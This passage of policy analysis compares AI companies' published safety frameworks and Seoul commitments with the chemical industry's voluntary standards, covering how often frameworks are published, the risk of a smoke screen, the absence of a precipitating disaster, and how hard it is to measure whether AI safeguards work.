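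Frameworks take little effort to write, which is another reason to expect a higher publication rate and makes 54% look rather poor. But it also makes publication weaker evidence that a company takes the risk seriously. King and Lenox warned that an industry standard can act as a "smoke screen" by making careful and careless members look alike. Safety frameworks are less prone to this because anyone can read them and see, for example, that Nvidia's has no capability threshold. These differences are lost when people cite only the number of companies that have a framework.

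The biggest difference is that the chemical industry made its promises after a disaster. People had seen what a chemical leak could do, and companies could see from polls how much public trust they had lost. In May 2024, no AI model had caused a catastrophe of the kind the Seoul commitments describe, and some signatories' leaders doubted that one ever would. AI companies should therefore follow through less than chemical and nuclear companies did. That could change quickly after a serious incident, so the first two years may be a poor guide to later ones.

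It is also harder to tell whether an AI company's efforts have worked. A researcher can measure whether a chemical plant released less benzene, but when a safeguard prevents a bioweapons attack, there is no event to record. Bengio and colleagues found important gaps in the evidence on how well AI safeguards work in the real world, partly because developers release new models so quickly. Even with perfect records of who ran which tests, nobody could yet compare the harm caused by AI companies that signed with the harm caused by those that did not, as King and Lenox did for chemical companies.
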